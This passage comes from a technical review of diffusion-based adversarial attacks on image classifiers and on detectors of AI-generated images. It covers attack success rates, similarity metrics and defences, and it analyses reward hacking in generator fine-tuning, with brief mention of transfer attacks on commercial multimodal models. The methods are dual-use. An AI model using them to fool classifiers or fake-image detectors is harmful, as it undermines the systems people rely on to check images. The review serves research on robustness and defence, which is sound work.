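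All the competing methods in these tests are unrestricted attacks, so the tests leave out the best attacks on pixels. Wang and colleagues ran many of those on the same 1,000 photographs, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. One, GRA, fooled a Swin transformer 70.9% of the time, more often than APA-GC fooled Swin-B. GRA did worse than APA-GC on MobileNet-v2 (83.5% against 97.6%) and much worse on a ViT (46.3% against 75.6%). The two groups may have used different versions of these classifiers, so the comparison is rough. Still, GRA's rates on MobileNet-v2 and Swin are well above ACA's, which suggests that ACA was not the strongest available baseline for transfer.

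### What each component adds

Jiang and colleagues also switched APA's components on and off, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Version | ASR on the surrogate | Average ASR on nine others |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level gradient only | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| With guidance at each step | 99.7% | 54.9% |
| With diffusion augmentation | 92.1% | 62.4% |
| With both (APA-SG) | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| With both and gradient checkpointing (APA-GC) | 99.7% | 88.0% |
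| APA-GC applied to the prompt embedding (APA-GC-P) | 99.5% | 62.1% |

The simplest version of APA transfers worse than ACA, at 48.3% against 59.5%, even though APA lets the starting latent move four times as far. A likely reason is the LoRA correction, which makes the generator resist changes to the latent. In that case, stage one weakens the attack, and the later components more than make up for it. The table has no version without the correction, so it cannot confirm this.

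Step-level guidance alone adds 6.6 points and augmentation alone adds 14.1. Together they add 27.0, more than the sum of their separate gains. Guidance may make the intermediate pictures more varied, which would make augmentation more effective. Gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, since with 1,000 pictures, a success rate near 50% on a single classifier has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

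Augmentation alone lowered success on the surrogate by 4.7 points but raised it on the other classifiers. This supports Jiang and colleagues' explanation that augmentation keeps the attack from overfitting to one model. Success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of transfer. Two versions of the attack had the same 99.7% success rate on the surrogate but fooled the other classifiers 54.9% and 88.0% of the time.

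The last improvement to the latent attack, from 75.3% to 88.0%, came with both exact gradients and a shorter trajectory, so the exact gradients may not account for all 12.7 points.

Jiang and colleagues also tried putting the attack reward into two other forms of step-level guidance, ordinary classifier guidance and the formula from *UPainting*. Both gave weaker attacks than APA's own version. The researchers attribute the difference to the cleaner pictures that APA's blend gives the classifier and to momentum across steps.

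### Measuring resemblance

Two measures do most of the work in judging whether an attacked picture still resembles its original. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches at the same position in both pictures. For patches $a$ and $b$ with mean brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

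The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The score for a whole picture is the average over its patches, and identical pictures score 1.

SSIM gives higher scores to attacks that recolour a photograph than to attacks that redraw it. For example, a patch of fur might have pixel values with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attack brightens the whole patch by 0.1, the hairs stay in place and SSIM is still 0.98. If the attack redraws the hairs in slightly different places, so that the correlation with the original patch is only 0.5, SSIM drops to 0.52, even though a person might not notice the change. Many implementations also convert both pictures to grey first, which hides a change of hue almost completely, so the green dog from the earlier example could score close to 1.

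LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a pretrained network computes for the two pictures:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x_{adv}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l \odot \big(\phi^l_{hw}(x) - \phi^l_{hw}(x_{adv})\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi^l_{hw}$ is the normalised list of features that layer $l$ computes at position $(h,w)$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The developers of LPIPS chose the weights $w_l$ to match people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Unlike SSIM, LPIPS tolerates small shifts in texture. However, LPIPS is built from the kind of features that classifiers rely on, and an attack that transfers between classifiers changes those features, so LPIPS may register differences that people cannot see.

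The next table adds the CLIP score, which uses a model trained on images and captions to measure how similar two pictures are in content. All pictures come from attacks on ResNet-50. cAdv and NCF are recolouring attacks.

| Attack | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | CLIP score (higher is closer) | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 32.0% |
| NCF | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 41.9% |
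| DiffPGD with momentum | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 57.5% |
| ACA | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 59.5% |
| APA-SG | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 75.3% |
| APA-GC | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 88.0% |
| APA-GC-P | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 62.1% |

APA-GC does better than ACA in every column. It does not give the closest pictures overall, since cAdv beats it on all three measures of resemblance, though cAdv fools other classifiers far less often. APA-GC-P may be the more impressive result. It transfers slightly better than ACA with about a quarter of the LPIPS distance. Its SSIM of 0.82 is also close to the 0.85 that the fitted generator scores when it redraws the photograph with no attack, so most of the loss on that measure comes from the redrawing. (Redrawing alone raises the error rate only from 6.8% to 7.6%.)

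SSIM figures for the same method can differ widely between papers. *ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also attacked ResNet-50 on the same dataset and measured an SSIM of 0.32 for NCF, compared with Jiang and colleagues' 0.83. The two papers are closer on LPIPS (0.31 and 0.40 for NCF, 0.34 and 0.37 for ACA). Zhao and colleagues also tested DiffAttack, which Jiang and colleagues leave out of their main comparison, and found an LPIPS of 0.137, as Pan and colleagues did. APA-GC's images are thus probably further from the originals than DiffAttack's, and ACA was easy to beat on resemblance.

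Jiang and colleagues also report two measures of a picture's attractiveness that, like those used for ACA, don't compare it with the original. APA-GC's pictures scored 5.39 on one measure, and the untouched photographs scored 4.99.

### Do the pictures keep their labels?

None of these measures can establish that a picture still matches its label. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that numbers cannot fully capture visual consistency, so they also inspected sample pictures themselves. In their samples, ACA disrupted the structure of the original, cAdv and NCF changed its colours or style, and APA made subtle changes, mostly in the background. If that pattern holds across the dataset, most of APA's pictures should still match their labels, because the labelled object is largely intact. But a few samples chosen for a figure are weak evidence about 1,000 pictures. Fazlija and colleagues did ask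 people, who judged images from all six attacks in their study to be clearly more modified than real photographs.

APA-GC would still beat ACA even if a fairly large share of its images no longer matched their labels. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it leads by 28.5 points. To erase that lead, its invalid successes would have to outnumber ACA's by more than a quarter of the test set, even though its images are closer to the originals on every measure. Its 88.0% success rate is still only an upper bound, because some of those successes may be invalid.

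Zhao and colleagues tested how much low-quality images inflate the success rates of earlier attacks, but did not test APA. They recalculated ASR after excluding images that failed a quality threshold. One threshold required a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 22, which allows a typical change of up to about 20 of the 255 steps per pixel value. PSNR depends only on the average squared difference between pixels. Under this threshold, ACA's average ASR over six classifiers, including the surrogate, fell from 63.9% to 7.7%. Under another threshold, based on FID, it fell only to 49.9%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the high transferability of such attacks comes mainly from unreasonable visual distortions.

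The PSNR threshold is too strict to support that conclusion. ACA's success on its own surrogate also fell, from 90.0% to 12.5%, which suggests that excluded pictures count as failures, and PSNR excludes a natural-looking picture with slightly different fur as readily as a distorted one. PSNR also favors the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, which changes only the main object and copies the rest of the photograph. The 14-point drop under the FID threshold is a more plausible estimate of how much ACA gains from bad pictures, although FID normally describes a set of images, not a single one. APA-GC's SSIM is only slightly higher than ACA's, so a strict pixel threshold would probably exclude many of its pictures too.

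Images that resemble the originals more closely can be less effective at fooling other classifiers. Zhao and colleagues' own attack had an LPIPS of 0.053, far below APA-GC's, but its images fooled the five classifiers other than the surrogate only 45.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% for ACA in the same test.

ASR also doesn't measure how serious an error is. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than 100 dog breeds, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier names a similar breed instead of the correct one. Mistaking one setter for another counts the same as mistaking a dog for a lorry, though many people would make the first error and it would rarely matter outside a benchmark.

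### One stage against two

To test whether separate stages help, Jiang and colleagues compared APA-SG with the one-stage version. As they raised $\lambda$, the one-stage version's weight on resemblance, its SSIM rose and its average ASR fell. APA-SG reached better combinations of SSIM and ASR than the one-stage version did at the settings they tried. They conclude that separating the goals brings the attack closer to Pareto optimality.

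The one-stage version also lacks the LoRA correction, so the result supports APA as a whole but doesn't show that separating the rewards causes the improvement. A fairer test would keep the correction in both versions and add the penalty to the second stage of one of them. If both performed equally well, the benefit would come from fitting the generator rather than from separating the rewards.

APA also does not remove the conflict between attack strength and image quality. When Jiang and colleagues applied guidance over more denoising steps, the attack became stronger but slower, and it damaged image quality more. Moving the attack from the latent to the prompt embedding cut LPIPS from 0.23 to 0.09 but lowered ASR by 26 points.

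### Results against defences

Jiang and colleagues used ViT-B to make adversarial images and tested them against twelve defences. Some defences alter the image before it reaches a classifier, for example by compressing it or reducing the number of colours. Others are specially trained classifiers. The table shows six of the defences.

| Defence | Error on untouched photographs | ASR of ACA | ASR of APA-GC |
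|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6.2% | 59.7% | 72.4% |
| Fewer colour levels | 17.6% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| DiffPure | 15.4% | 63.7% | 71.2% |
| Inc-v3ens3 (adversarially trained, 2018 method) | 6.8% | 59.8% | 72.5% |
| Shape-ResNet (trained to rely on shape) | 6.7% | 60.8% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B-CvSt (adversarially trained, 2023 method) | 8.4% | 51.1% | 42.1% |
| Average of all twelve | 6.9% | 57.5% | 70.2% |

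Defences that alter the picture before classifying it had almost no effect on APA-GC's success rate. Without them, APA-GC fooled the classifier, Inc-v3ens3, 72.5% of the time. Compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and DiffPure each changed that rate by less than two percentage points, and the last two also made the classifier much less accurate on ordinary photographs. DiffPure may have so little effect because a diffusion model has already denoised APA's pictures.

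ViT-B-CvSt is the exception. APA-GC fooled it on 42.1% of pictures, nine percentage points below ACA and only three above SAE, a simple recolouring attack from 2018. This is more striking because the pictures were made using another ViT-B, which has the same basic design and differs mainly in its training. In adversarial training, a classifier is trained on attacked pictures with their correct labels. Inc-v3ens3 was trained on single-step attacks made on other models, whereas more recent methods attack the classifier itself, over several steps, while it trains.

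The order of the attacks also reverses on this classifier, with ACA ahead of APA-SG (45.6%) and APA-SG ahead of APA-GC. Attacks that follow an ordinary surrogate's gradient more exactly seem to achieve less against a classifier that has learned to ignore such changes. ACA may do better because it changes more of what the picture shows. If so, some of its lead could come from pictures whose subject has changed, where the classifier's new label could be correct. People would have to look at the pictures to settle this.

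Jiang and colleagues write that existing defences remain ineffective against unrestricted attacks. Their results support this for eleven of the twelve defences, several of which date from 2018 or earlier. The results also suggest that modern adversarial training makes APA considerably less effective, even though it prepares classifiers for small pixel changes and not for redrawn pictures. A fuller test would include more classifiers trained this way and would also use one as the surrogate, as a determined attacker could.

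### Newer models

The ten target classifiers come from papers published between 2015 and 2022, and all of them assign labels from ImageNet's fixed list. Current multimodal models are trained on far more varied data and answer questions about a picture in free text, so a high ASR on ResNet-152 is little evidence that the attack would work on them. Jiang and colleagues extended APA to targeted attacks, object detection and visual question answering. They present these extensions as a demonstration of flexibility, and their main results are still for untargeted attacks on classifiers.

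Other attacks do transfer to commercial multimodal models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports success rates of 100% on GPT-5, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Claude 4.0, up from 98%, 83% and 8% for the method it improves on. The attack differs from APA, and all three models now have successors, but the results show how much one attack's success can vary between models. An average over ten ImageNet classifiers could not predict such differences, so APA needs to be tested separately on each model beyond those classifiers.

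## Is an attack objective a preference, and how does it relate to reward hacking?

Jiang and colleagues present APA as the first method to treat unrestricted attacks as preference alignment. Describing the attacker's goal as a preference matters because it lets researchers diagnose failures as reward hacking and use remedies developed for generators tuned to human taste.

### Objections to the word

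In Diffusion-DPO, people choose between two pictures, and training infers what they value from many such choices. APA instead scores resemblance with a formula and the attack with a classifier's loss, so no person makes a choice. The objection that such scores aren't human preferences applies well beyond APA. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for producing small image files, and Jiang and colleagues follow common usage when they count that work as alignment.

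The word "preference" fits the first stage less well. This stage trains the generator on one photograph with the ordinary diffusion loss, which becomes a reward only because its sign is flipped. Any training loss can be made a reward this way, so by this standard nearly all machine learning would count as preference alignment.

APA's second stage changes only a latent. After the attack, the attacker can discard the latent and the LoRA correction, and the generator is no more likely to produce adversarial images than before. DPO and DDPO, by contrast, change how a generator responds to every later prompt, and some researchers have trained generators' weights to fool detectors. But alignment researchers also use "alignment" for methods that leave the weights unchanged. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh et al., 2025) raises an aesthetic score by adjusting the noise that a frozen generator starts from, and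 calls this inference-time alignment. APA's second stage is much the same procedure with a different reward.

APA also differs from many alignment methods in how it keeps the picture from changing too much. Those methods use a KL penalty, which penalizes every departure from the pretrained generator. APA instead limits how far each number in the starting latent may move. It applies no penalty within this limit, even when the picture changes a lot, and never exceeds the limit to gain more reward. The limit is also loose. The latent's values have a standard deviation of about 1, so moving all of them by the maximum of 0.4 moves the latent by about 40% of its length.

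Zhai and colleagues prove that such a limit cannot guarantee a similar image, because two starting noises that are close together can produce images that are far apart. Jiang and colleagues had noticed the same sensitivity, so they fit the generator to the photograph first.

A standard KL penalty would not suit APA either. It favours pictures that the pretrained generator would plausibly have produced for the prompt, so it would allow a different dog in the same garden, but the attacker has to keep this particular dog. DDIM also turns each latent into exactly one picture, and the KL divergence between two such single-picture distributions is infinite unless the pictures are identical, so the penalty would be the same for a slightly altered dog and a ruined one. Zhai and colleagues avoid the infinite divergence by using a version of DDIM that adds random noise at each step, so that each starting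 noise leads to a range of pictures.

### What the comparison gets right

APA resembles ordinary alignment more closely in its structure than in its details.

| | Tuning for human taste | APA |
|---|---|---|
| The real goal | People like the picture | Hidden classifiers mislabel it |
| The differentiable substitute | A network trained on people's choices | The loss of a surrogate classifier |
| What keeps the picture plausible | The pretrained generator, often with a KL penalty | A generator fitted to the photograph, with a limit on the latent |
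| What changes | Usually the generator's weights | The latent of one picture |

A developer cannot ask people about every training image, and an attacker cannot compute gradients through a hidden classifier. Each therefore optimises a substitute and hopes that the result will also hold for the people or classifier it stands in for.

The division between a prior and a reward is also the same. Let $p_{fit}$ be the distribution of pictures from the generator after stage one. If APA used a KL penalty towards this fitted generator, and drew pictures at random instead of searching for one, the solution of the alignment objective would be

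$$p^*(x) \propto p_{fit}(x)\; e^{R_a(x)/\beta} = p_{fit}(x)\; f(y \mid x)^{-1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, a picture that is 100 times less likely than a faithful copy under the fitted generator gets a higher probability from the formula only if it lowers the classifier's probability for "dog" more than 100-fold, say from 99% to below 1%. APA does not sample from this distribution, but in the formula's terms, stage one changes the prior from "plausible pictures" to "pictures like this photograph", and stage two optimises for the reward.

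None of the reported gains clearly depends on describing the attack as preference alignment. Momentum, step-level guidance and gradient checkpointing all come from earlier work. Random resizing and padding were already common in pixel-based attacks, and Jiang and colleagues report that stronger transformations from that work improve APA further. Guidance, augmentation and fuller gradients account for the rise in average transfer from 48.3% to 88.0%, and they would work equally well without the preference framing.

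The two-stage design owes more to the preference-alignment framing, since it came from thinking about conflicting rewards. But the one-stage comparison did not isolate the benefit of separating the stages, and Zhang and colleagues had already fitted generators to single images for morphing. The framing probably helped the researchers combine these parts, which is a real contribution, though experiments on the finished method can't measure it.

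### Reward hacking as an attack on the reward model

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a formal definition of a hackable reward. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy used in training, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average reward of the images from generator $\pi$. The proxy is hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{ref}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

A generator can earn the highest possible proxy reward and still have a lower true reward than the pretrained generator. In the earlier example, the pretrained generator produces images A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose A and B are dogs, but C, which has the highest proxy reward, is a cat drawn by mistake. If the true reward is 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else, the pretrained generator averages 0.95, while a generator that produces only C maximizes the proxy reward and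 has a true reward of 0. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 1$, the average true reward is 0.58, which is still below the original 0.95.

In real image generators, Liu and colleagues describe scores that keep rising late in training while artefacts appear, colours become oversaturated and styles grow monotonous. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat this as an adversarial attack on the reward model. A reward model is the same kind of network as a classifier, so it can have the same weakness to tiny, meaningless changes. When DRaFT or AlignProp tunes a generator, the chain of derivatives begins with the gradient of the reward with respect to the image:

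$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0}\, r$$

A gradient attack on pixels starts from the same kind of gradient, $\nabla_x J$, but uses it to change the pixels directly. The tuning method changes the generator's weights, which all images share, so it can find only weaknesses that the generator can learn to exploit.

*Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes reward hacking to the use of the same reward at every denoising step, which lets the generator accumulate reward through shortcuts such as repetitive structures. Jiang and colleagues gave a related reason for adding guidance at each step. But repeated use of the reward cannot be the whole cause, because Kim and Sim show hacking in a version of DRaFT that passes the gradient back through only the last step.

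### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim expect a reward model to be least reliable where its score changes abruptly. They define the sharpness of a reward $r$ as the average amount by which the score can fall when an image changes by less than $\rho$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x+\epsilon)\,\right]$$

Finding the true minimum would require a search around every image, so they take a single step against the gradient:

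$$\min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x+\epsilon) \approx r\left(x - \rho\, \frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)$$

If the reward is roughly linear over that distance, the drop is $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. Suppose one image has a reward of 0.30 and a gradient of length 5, and another has a reward of 0.28 and a gradient of length 1. With $\rho = 0.01$, the worst nearby scores are 0.25 and 0.27. The first image has the higher ordinary reward, but the second has the higher flattened reward, which uses the worst nearby score.

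To test whether sharpness goes with poor quality, Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT. The reward came from HPSv2, a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer. During training, they tracked sharpness and the scores from two similar networks not used in the tuning, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

These correlations fit the hypothesis but cannot establish a cause. The measurements come from successive points in training, and any two quantities that rise or fall steadily during training will correlate. PickScore and ImageReward are also imperfect substitutes for human judgment and could share some of HPSv2's weaknesses.

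The remedy gives better evidence, because it changes sharpness and measures what follows. Kim and Sim leave the reward model as it is and tune the generator on the flattened reward:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r\big(x_0(\theta + \epsilon_\theta) + \delta,\; c\big)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the image and $\epsilon_\theta$ is a small change to the generator's weights, each chosen with one gradient step to lower the reward. The generator then learns to raise the reward after both changes. This reverses the usual roles in adversarial training, because the reward model stays fixed while the generator learns to produce images whose rewards stay high under attack.

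The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts. HPSv2.1 is the measure closest to the training reward. DRaFT-LV is the DRaFT variant that uses only the last denoising step.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
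| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with flattening | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |

Without flattening, AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score rises while its PickScore falls below that of the original generator, which is a mild form of reward hacking. Flattening raises all three scores, adding another seven points to the score used for training. If flattening only prevented hacking, we would expect that score to rise more slowly. Flattening may therefore have made AlignProp's optimisation more effective in general, with less hacking as one result.

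Gains were smaller for methods that already worked well. With DRTune, another method that uses reward gradients, HPSv2.1 rose from 34.93 to 35.57 and PickScore barely changed. Kim and Sim report the resulting ImageReward score as 1.452 in one table but 0.903 in another and in the text, so the lower figure is safer. They also say that changing the image and changing the weights each help on their own, but with DRTune either change alone slightly lowered PickScore. Improvements on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, two newer generators, were mostly small.

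Kim and Sim evaluated their method mostly with scoring networks, which is a limitation in a study of how such networks fail. They also asked 17 people to compare pictures, and the answers supported the method, but they acknowledge that 17 people are too few for firm conclusions.

Attack researchers had already used flatness. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 attack that improves transfer by looking for flat maxima of the loss, where an image keeps fooling the surrogate after small changes. Flatness helps a developer find pictures that people really like and helps an attacker find errors that other classifiers share, because in both cases it avoids solutions that depend on one network's exact details.

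### Penalising only the suspicious images

A KL penalty is the usual protection against reward hacking, but it also slows useful learning. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes. Runs with and without it produced images with similar faults when they reached similar rewards. A fair comparison must therefore match generators on reward, not just on training time.

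He and colleagues argue that the penalty is necessary only for images that the proxy overrates. Under the solution of the KL objective, the relative probability of two images, $a$ and $b$, is

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{ref}(a)}{p_{ref}(b)}\; e^{(\tilde R(a) - \tilde R(b))/\beta}$$

If the proxy ranks two images correctly, the exponential shifts probability toward the better one, and the penalty only limits that shift. The proxy does harm when it ranks the worse image higher, because the exponential then shifts probability toward that image.

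Nobody knows the true ranking during training, so GARDO measures disagreement between reward models. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other rewards. Suppose the generator is being trained to write legible text. An image that beats 90% of its batch on legibility, but only 20% on an aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward, gets 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which marks it as suspicious. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to roughly the most suspicious tenth of the images. It also updates the reference generator periodically, so that the penalty does not tie training to an outdated model, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the others in their group.

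He and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for legible text. They did not use HPSv3, a newer network that predicts human preferences, in training. They trained each tuned generator for 600 steps.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
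| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO passes the equal-reward comparison here, with nearly the same text accuracy as the run without a penalty and a much higher HPSv3 score. It did less well on GenEval, which tests object numbers, colours and positions. Both runs scored 0.95 on GenEval, and GARDO's HPSv3 score was higher, at 9.27 against 6.73, but still below the original generator's 9.70.

They also found that some of the hacking comes from GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. If four images have rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the rewards were 0, 0, 0 and 1. This can turn a meaningless difference into a strong training signal. Without the division, the HPSv3 score fell slightly less, to 8.32 instead of 8.11.

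### Limiting the picture instead of the noise

MIRA is the remedy closest to APA because it deals with hacking in methods that change the starting noise. Zhai and colleagues used an earlier method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), to generate a picture of a fly with a high aesthetic score, and got an attractive picture with no fly in it. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced an almost black image without the white cat from the prompt. DNO already restricted the noise, but this evidently did not prevent these results.

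MIRA penalises changes in the distribution of pictures instead. If $z_0$ is the original noise and $z$ the adjusted noise, it would ideally minimise

$$-r(x_0, c) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid z, c)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_0 \mid z_0, c)\big)$$

The divergence is too expensive to compute for images. Zhai and colleagues replace it with a sum over denoising steps that uses the score $s$, the gradient of the log-probability that a diffusion model supplies at each step:

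$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big(\|s(x_t \mid z_0, c)\|^2 - \|s(x_t \mid z, c)\|^2\Big)\right]$$

This substitute compares the lengths of the scores but not their directions, so it could be close to zero for two quite different pictures. Zhai and colleagues leave to future work how closely it tracks the real divergence.

An independent measure suggests it works reasonably well in practice. CMMD, a distance between two sets of images, was 0.063 between MIRA's pictures and those of the original generator, compared with 0.281 for DNO. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though MIRA's aesthetic scores were lower. On SDXL, with a different reward and different prompts, they preferred MIRA's pictures in only 55.8% of comparisons.

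APA deals with the same weakness by fitting the generator to the photograph, whereas MIRA leaves the generator unchanged and measures the change in its output. Neither directly checks that a person would still see a fly or a dog.

### Success, overfitting and hacking in APA

Jiang and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean both ruining the image and overfitting to the surrogate model. These problems have different symptoms and remedies.

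| Outcome | Surrogate | Other classifiers | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Wrong | Wrong | The same dog |
| Overfitting | Wrong | Right | The same dog |
| Hacking | Wrong | Often wrong as well | A distorted dog, or no dog |

The attack is meant to fool the surrogate, so a high surrogate loss is not a fault in itself. If the picture fools only the surrogate, the attack has overfitted. This is not reward hacking as He and colleagues define it, because their definition requires that pursuing the proxy leave the true goal worse off than at the start. Even the simplest version of APA, which has the widest gap between the surrogate and other classifiers, fooled those other classifiers about seven times as often as untouched photographs did. The attack still makes progress towards its goal, though much less than the surrogate loss suggests.

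Ruining the picture is a better example of reward hacking. The attacker wants the image to fool the classifier and still resemble the original photograph, and that resemblance was perfect before the attack. If the result no longer shows a dog, "not a dog" is the correct answer, so the rise in the surrogate's loss doesn't reflect anything the attacker wanted.

Testing an attack on more classifiers exposes overfitting, but it can hide reward hacking, because a ruined picture fools almost any classifier. *VENOM* (2025), which introduces another diffusion attack, attributes the high transfer rates of rival methods to images whose original content is completely distorted. VENOM's own results may have the same problem. When Zhao and colleagues filtered images by FID, VENOM's average success rate fell from 58.7% to 30.1%, a steeper drop than ACA's. Such filters also reject some natural-looking pictures,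 so reward hacking doesn't explain the whole drop.

In APA, diffusion augmentation counters overfitting and the LoRA correction counters distortion. Calling both problems reward hacking makes it harder to see that solving one is only weak evidence of having solved the other. For example, an attack could transfer to every classifier tested because it had ruined the images.

### Accident and intention

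Reward hacking and the attack in APA both change a model's score without a matching change in what the score is supposed to measure, but the people running the optimisation have opposite aims. In APA, they want the classifier to make a mistake. A developer who tunes a generator for beauty gains nothing when it starts to produce oversaturated pictures, and can stop training early, go back to an older version or choose another reward.

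A robust reward model helps a developer because the generator can't raise the reward with small, meaningless changes and has to improve the picture instead. The same robustness makes an attack harder when the reward comes from fooling a surrogate model. If small changes can't fool the surrogate, the attacker has to change what the picture shows, which the attack is meant to leave unchanged. Gaziv and colleagues saw something close to this when they used a robust network to guide changes to photographs and people stopped recognising the animals in them.

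Intention also affects how easily a hack can be detected. GARDO can find suspicious images because accidental hacks tend to score highly on one reward model but not on the others. An attacker who wants the attack to transfer looks for images that many classifiers misclassify. If GARDO's test used the losses of several classifiers as its rewards, an image that fooled only the surrogate would stand out, but one that fooled all of them would produce little disagreement and pass as reliable.

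## Can a generator trained to attack help the defender?

APA has to start again for every photograph, whereas a trained attacker, like the generator Clark and colleagues tuned with DRaFT, uses the same weights for every new picture. A defender can also use such a generator by collecting its pictures, labelling them correctly and retraining the model that misclassified them.

Several groups have tried this with detectors of AI-generated images, which classify each image as "real" or "fake". This avoids much of the label problem in attacks on ImageNet classifiers, because "fake" is the correct label for every image a generator makes, whatever it shows.

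### From one image to many

Let $G_\theta(z,c)$ be the picture that a generator with weights $\theta$ makes from noise $z$ and prompt $c$, and let $R$ be the reward for fooling the detector. The two kinds of attack solve different problems:

$$\text{per-image:}\;\; \max_{z}\, R\big(G_\theta(z,c)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{trained:}\;\; \max_{\Delta\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,c}\, R\big(G_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z,c)\big)$$

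A per-image attack searches for a $z$ that works for one picture, while training searches for one change to the weights that raises the average reward over all noises and prompts. After training, the attacker needs no more gradients and can make a new adversarial picture as quickly as an ordinary one.

A trained attacker takes less total time than a per-image search after $T/(s-g)$ pictures, where $T$ is the training time in seconds, and $s$ and $g$ are the seconds per picture for the search and for ordinary generation. In *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), training the attacker in the PROBE method took 25 GPU-hours, and ordinary generation took about 3.6 seconds per picture. ACA takes 125 seconds per picture, so PROBE would break even after about 740 pictures. This estimate is rough because ACA has to preserve a particular photograph and PROBE does not. *Tricking Synthetic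 Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Its trained network alters a finished image in a single pass, at least 28 times faster than one of the per-image attacks tested.

A trained attacker uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can miss a weakness that exists only in one picture. *PolyJuice Makes It Real* (2025) describes a method between training an attacker and computing a separate attack for each image. It computes one attack for a whole distribution of images and reuses it on any of them. This method is also meant to strengthen detectors.

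### PROBE

Detectors usually recognise pictures from the generator used in their training and often miss pictures from other generators. Cao and colleagues argue that ordinary sampling covers too little of what a generator can draw, and that more pictures of the same kind will not help much. PROBE therefore uses the detector's errors to find unusual pictures. It trains a LoRA correction $\Delta\theta$ to minimise

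$$\mathbb{E}_{z,c}\Big[-\log\big(1-p(\text{fake}\mid x)\big) + \lambda\,\big\|\gamma(x)-\gamma(x_{ref})\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the picture from the corrected generator, $x_{ref}$ is the picture the original generator makes from the same noise and prompt, and $p(\text{fake}\mid x)$ is the detector's probability that $x$ is AI-generated. The function $\gamma$ extracts features with a pretrained network, so the second term penalizes perceptual differences between $x$ and $x_{ref}$. Unlike a KL penalty, it compares the two pictures directly.

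Like ACA's $\beta$, the weight $\lambda$ sets how much resemblance training will give up to fool the detector.

To save memory, PROBE updates the weights using only five of its 35 denoising steps. It also takes a shortcut much like ACA's skip gradient. Cao and colleagues ran the generator once through 20,000 captions of everyday photographs and saved the pictures it made along the way. They then retrained the detector on these pictures, real photographs and the original training data.

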